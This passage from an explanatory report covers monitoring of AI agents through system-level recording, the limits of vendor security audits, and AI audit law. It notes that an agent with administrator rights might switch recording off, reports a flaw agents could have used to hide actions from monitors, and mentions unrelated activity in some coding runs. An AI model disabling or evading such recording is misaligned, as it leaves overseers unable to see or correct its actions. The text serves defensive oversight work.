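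At the insurer, the first stream would contain the engineer's request and the agent's command to run the script. The second could show that the script opened the claims log and connected to the supplier's server. Bühler and colleagues' AgentSpy experiments also relied on this kind of system-level recording, and found unrelated activity in some successful coding runs.

AgentSight can collect full prompts and answers, which makes the record more complete but also more sensitive, so the insurer would have good reason to keep it on its own systems. The tool also can't record what happens on other machines, and an agent with administrator rights might be able to switch it off. Remote attestation could show an outsider that the right recording program was running, but not that all the agent's work took place where the program could record it.

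METR's October advice to treat recording tools as critical to security also applies to AgentSight. If the recording fails, every monitor and evaluator that depends on it may see nothing wrong. In the summer pilot at OpenAI, for example, METR and Redwood found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified this.

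The insurer should let very few people, and no AI agents, change the recording software. It should also raise an alarm when a machine stops sending records, and regularly have someone try to evade the recording.

### What a vendor's security certificate covers

Monitor vendors often answer questions about trust with a SOC 2 report. SOC 2 is a standard from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants for checking how a service company protects its systems and data. The report gives an independent accounting firm's opinion and describes the system the firm examined. It is not a certificate, though people call it one. A Type 1 report covers the design of the vendor's safeguards on one date. A Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period, usually between three months and a year.

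A good Type 2 report could tell the insurer that the vendor removed former employees' access promptly and kept its systems up to date. It wouldn't show that:

- the monitor catches misbehaviour, because the accountants don't test its accuracy;
- the whole company is secure, since the vendor decides which services the report covers;
- the vendor handles personal data properly, unless it chose to include the optional privacy criteria;
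- the grading model's provider is secure, because the report can leave suppliers out.

A report's scope matters more than the logo on the vendor's website. METR's stolen API key came from a researcher's personal cloud machine, which a report on an organisation's main service could easily leave out. A report on a vendor's cloud also gives little information about a self-hosted monitor, because the insurer runs the server.

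ISO 27001, an international standard, does lead to a certificate, which shows that a company has a working system for managing security risks within a stated scope. The audit doesn't test the monitor's accuracy either. The vendor chooses and pays its auditor for both ISO 27001 and SOC 2. SOC 2 reports are also usually confidential, so the insurer could read one under a non-disclosure agreement but its patients couldn't.

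### When the law requires an audit

Evaluators have little bargaining power as long as developers can refuse them access. Illinois has an AI audit law, SB 315, with provisions on auditors' access, confidentiality and publication. Any such law has to deal with all three together, because broad access does little for the public if the auditor can't publish anything. Strict confidentiality rules can make developers more willing to open their records, but also give them more grounds for redactions.

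A legal duty to be audited wouldn't by itself make auditors independent. Companies listed on American stock exchanges must have their accounts audited even if they dislike the terms, but they choose and pay the accounting firm. The firm, however, answers to a public regulator that can inspect its work and punish it. An AI regulator with similar powers could read an auditor's full report and check the redactions without making the developer's trade secrets public.
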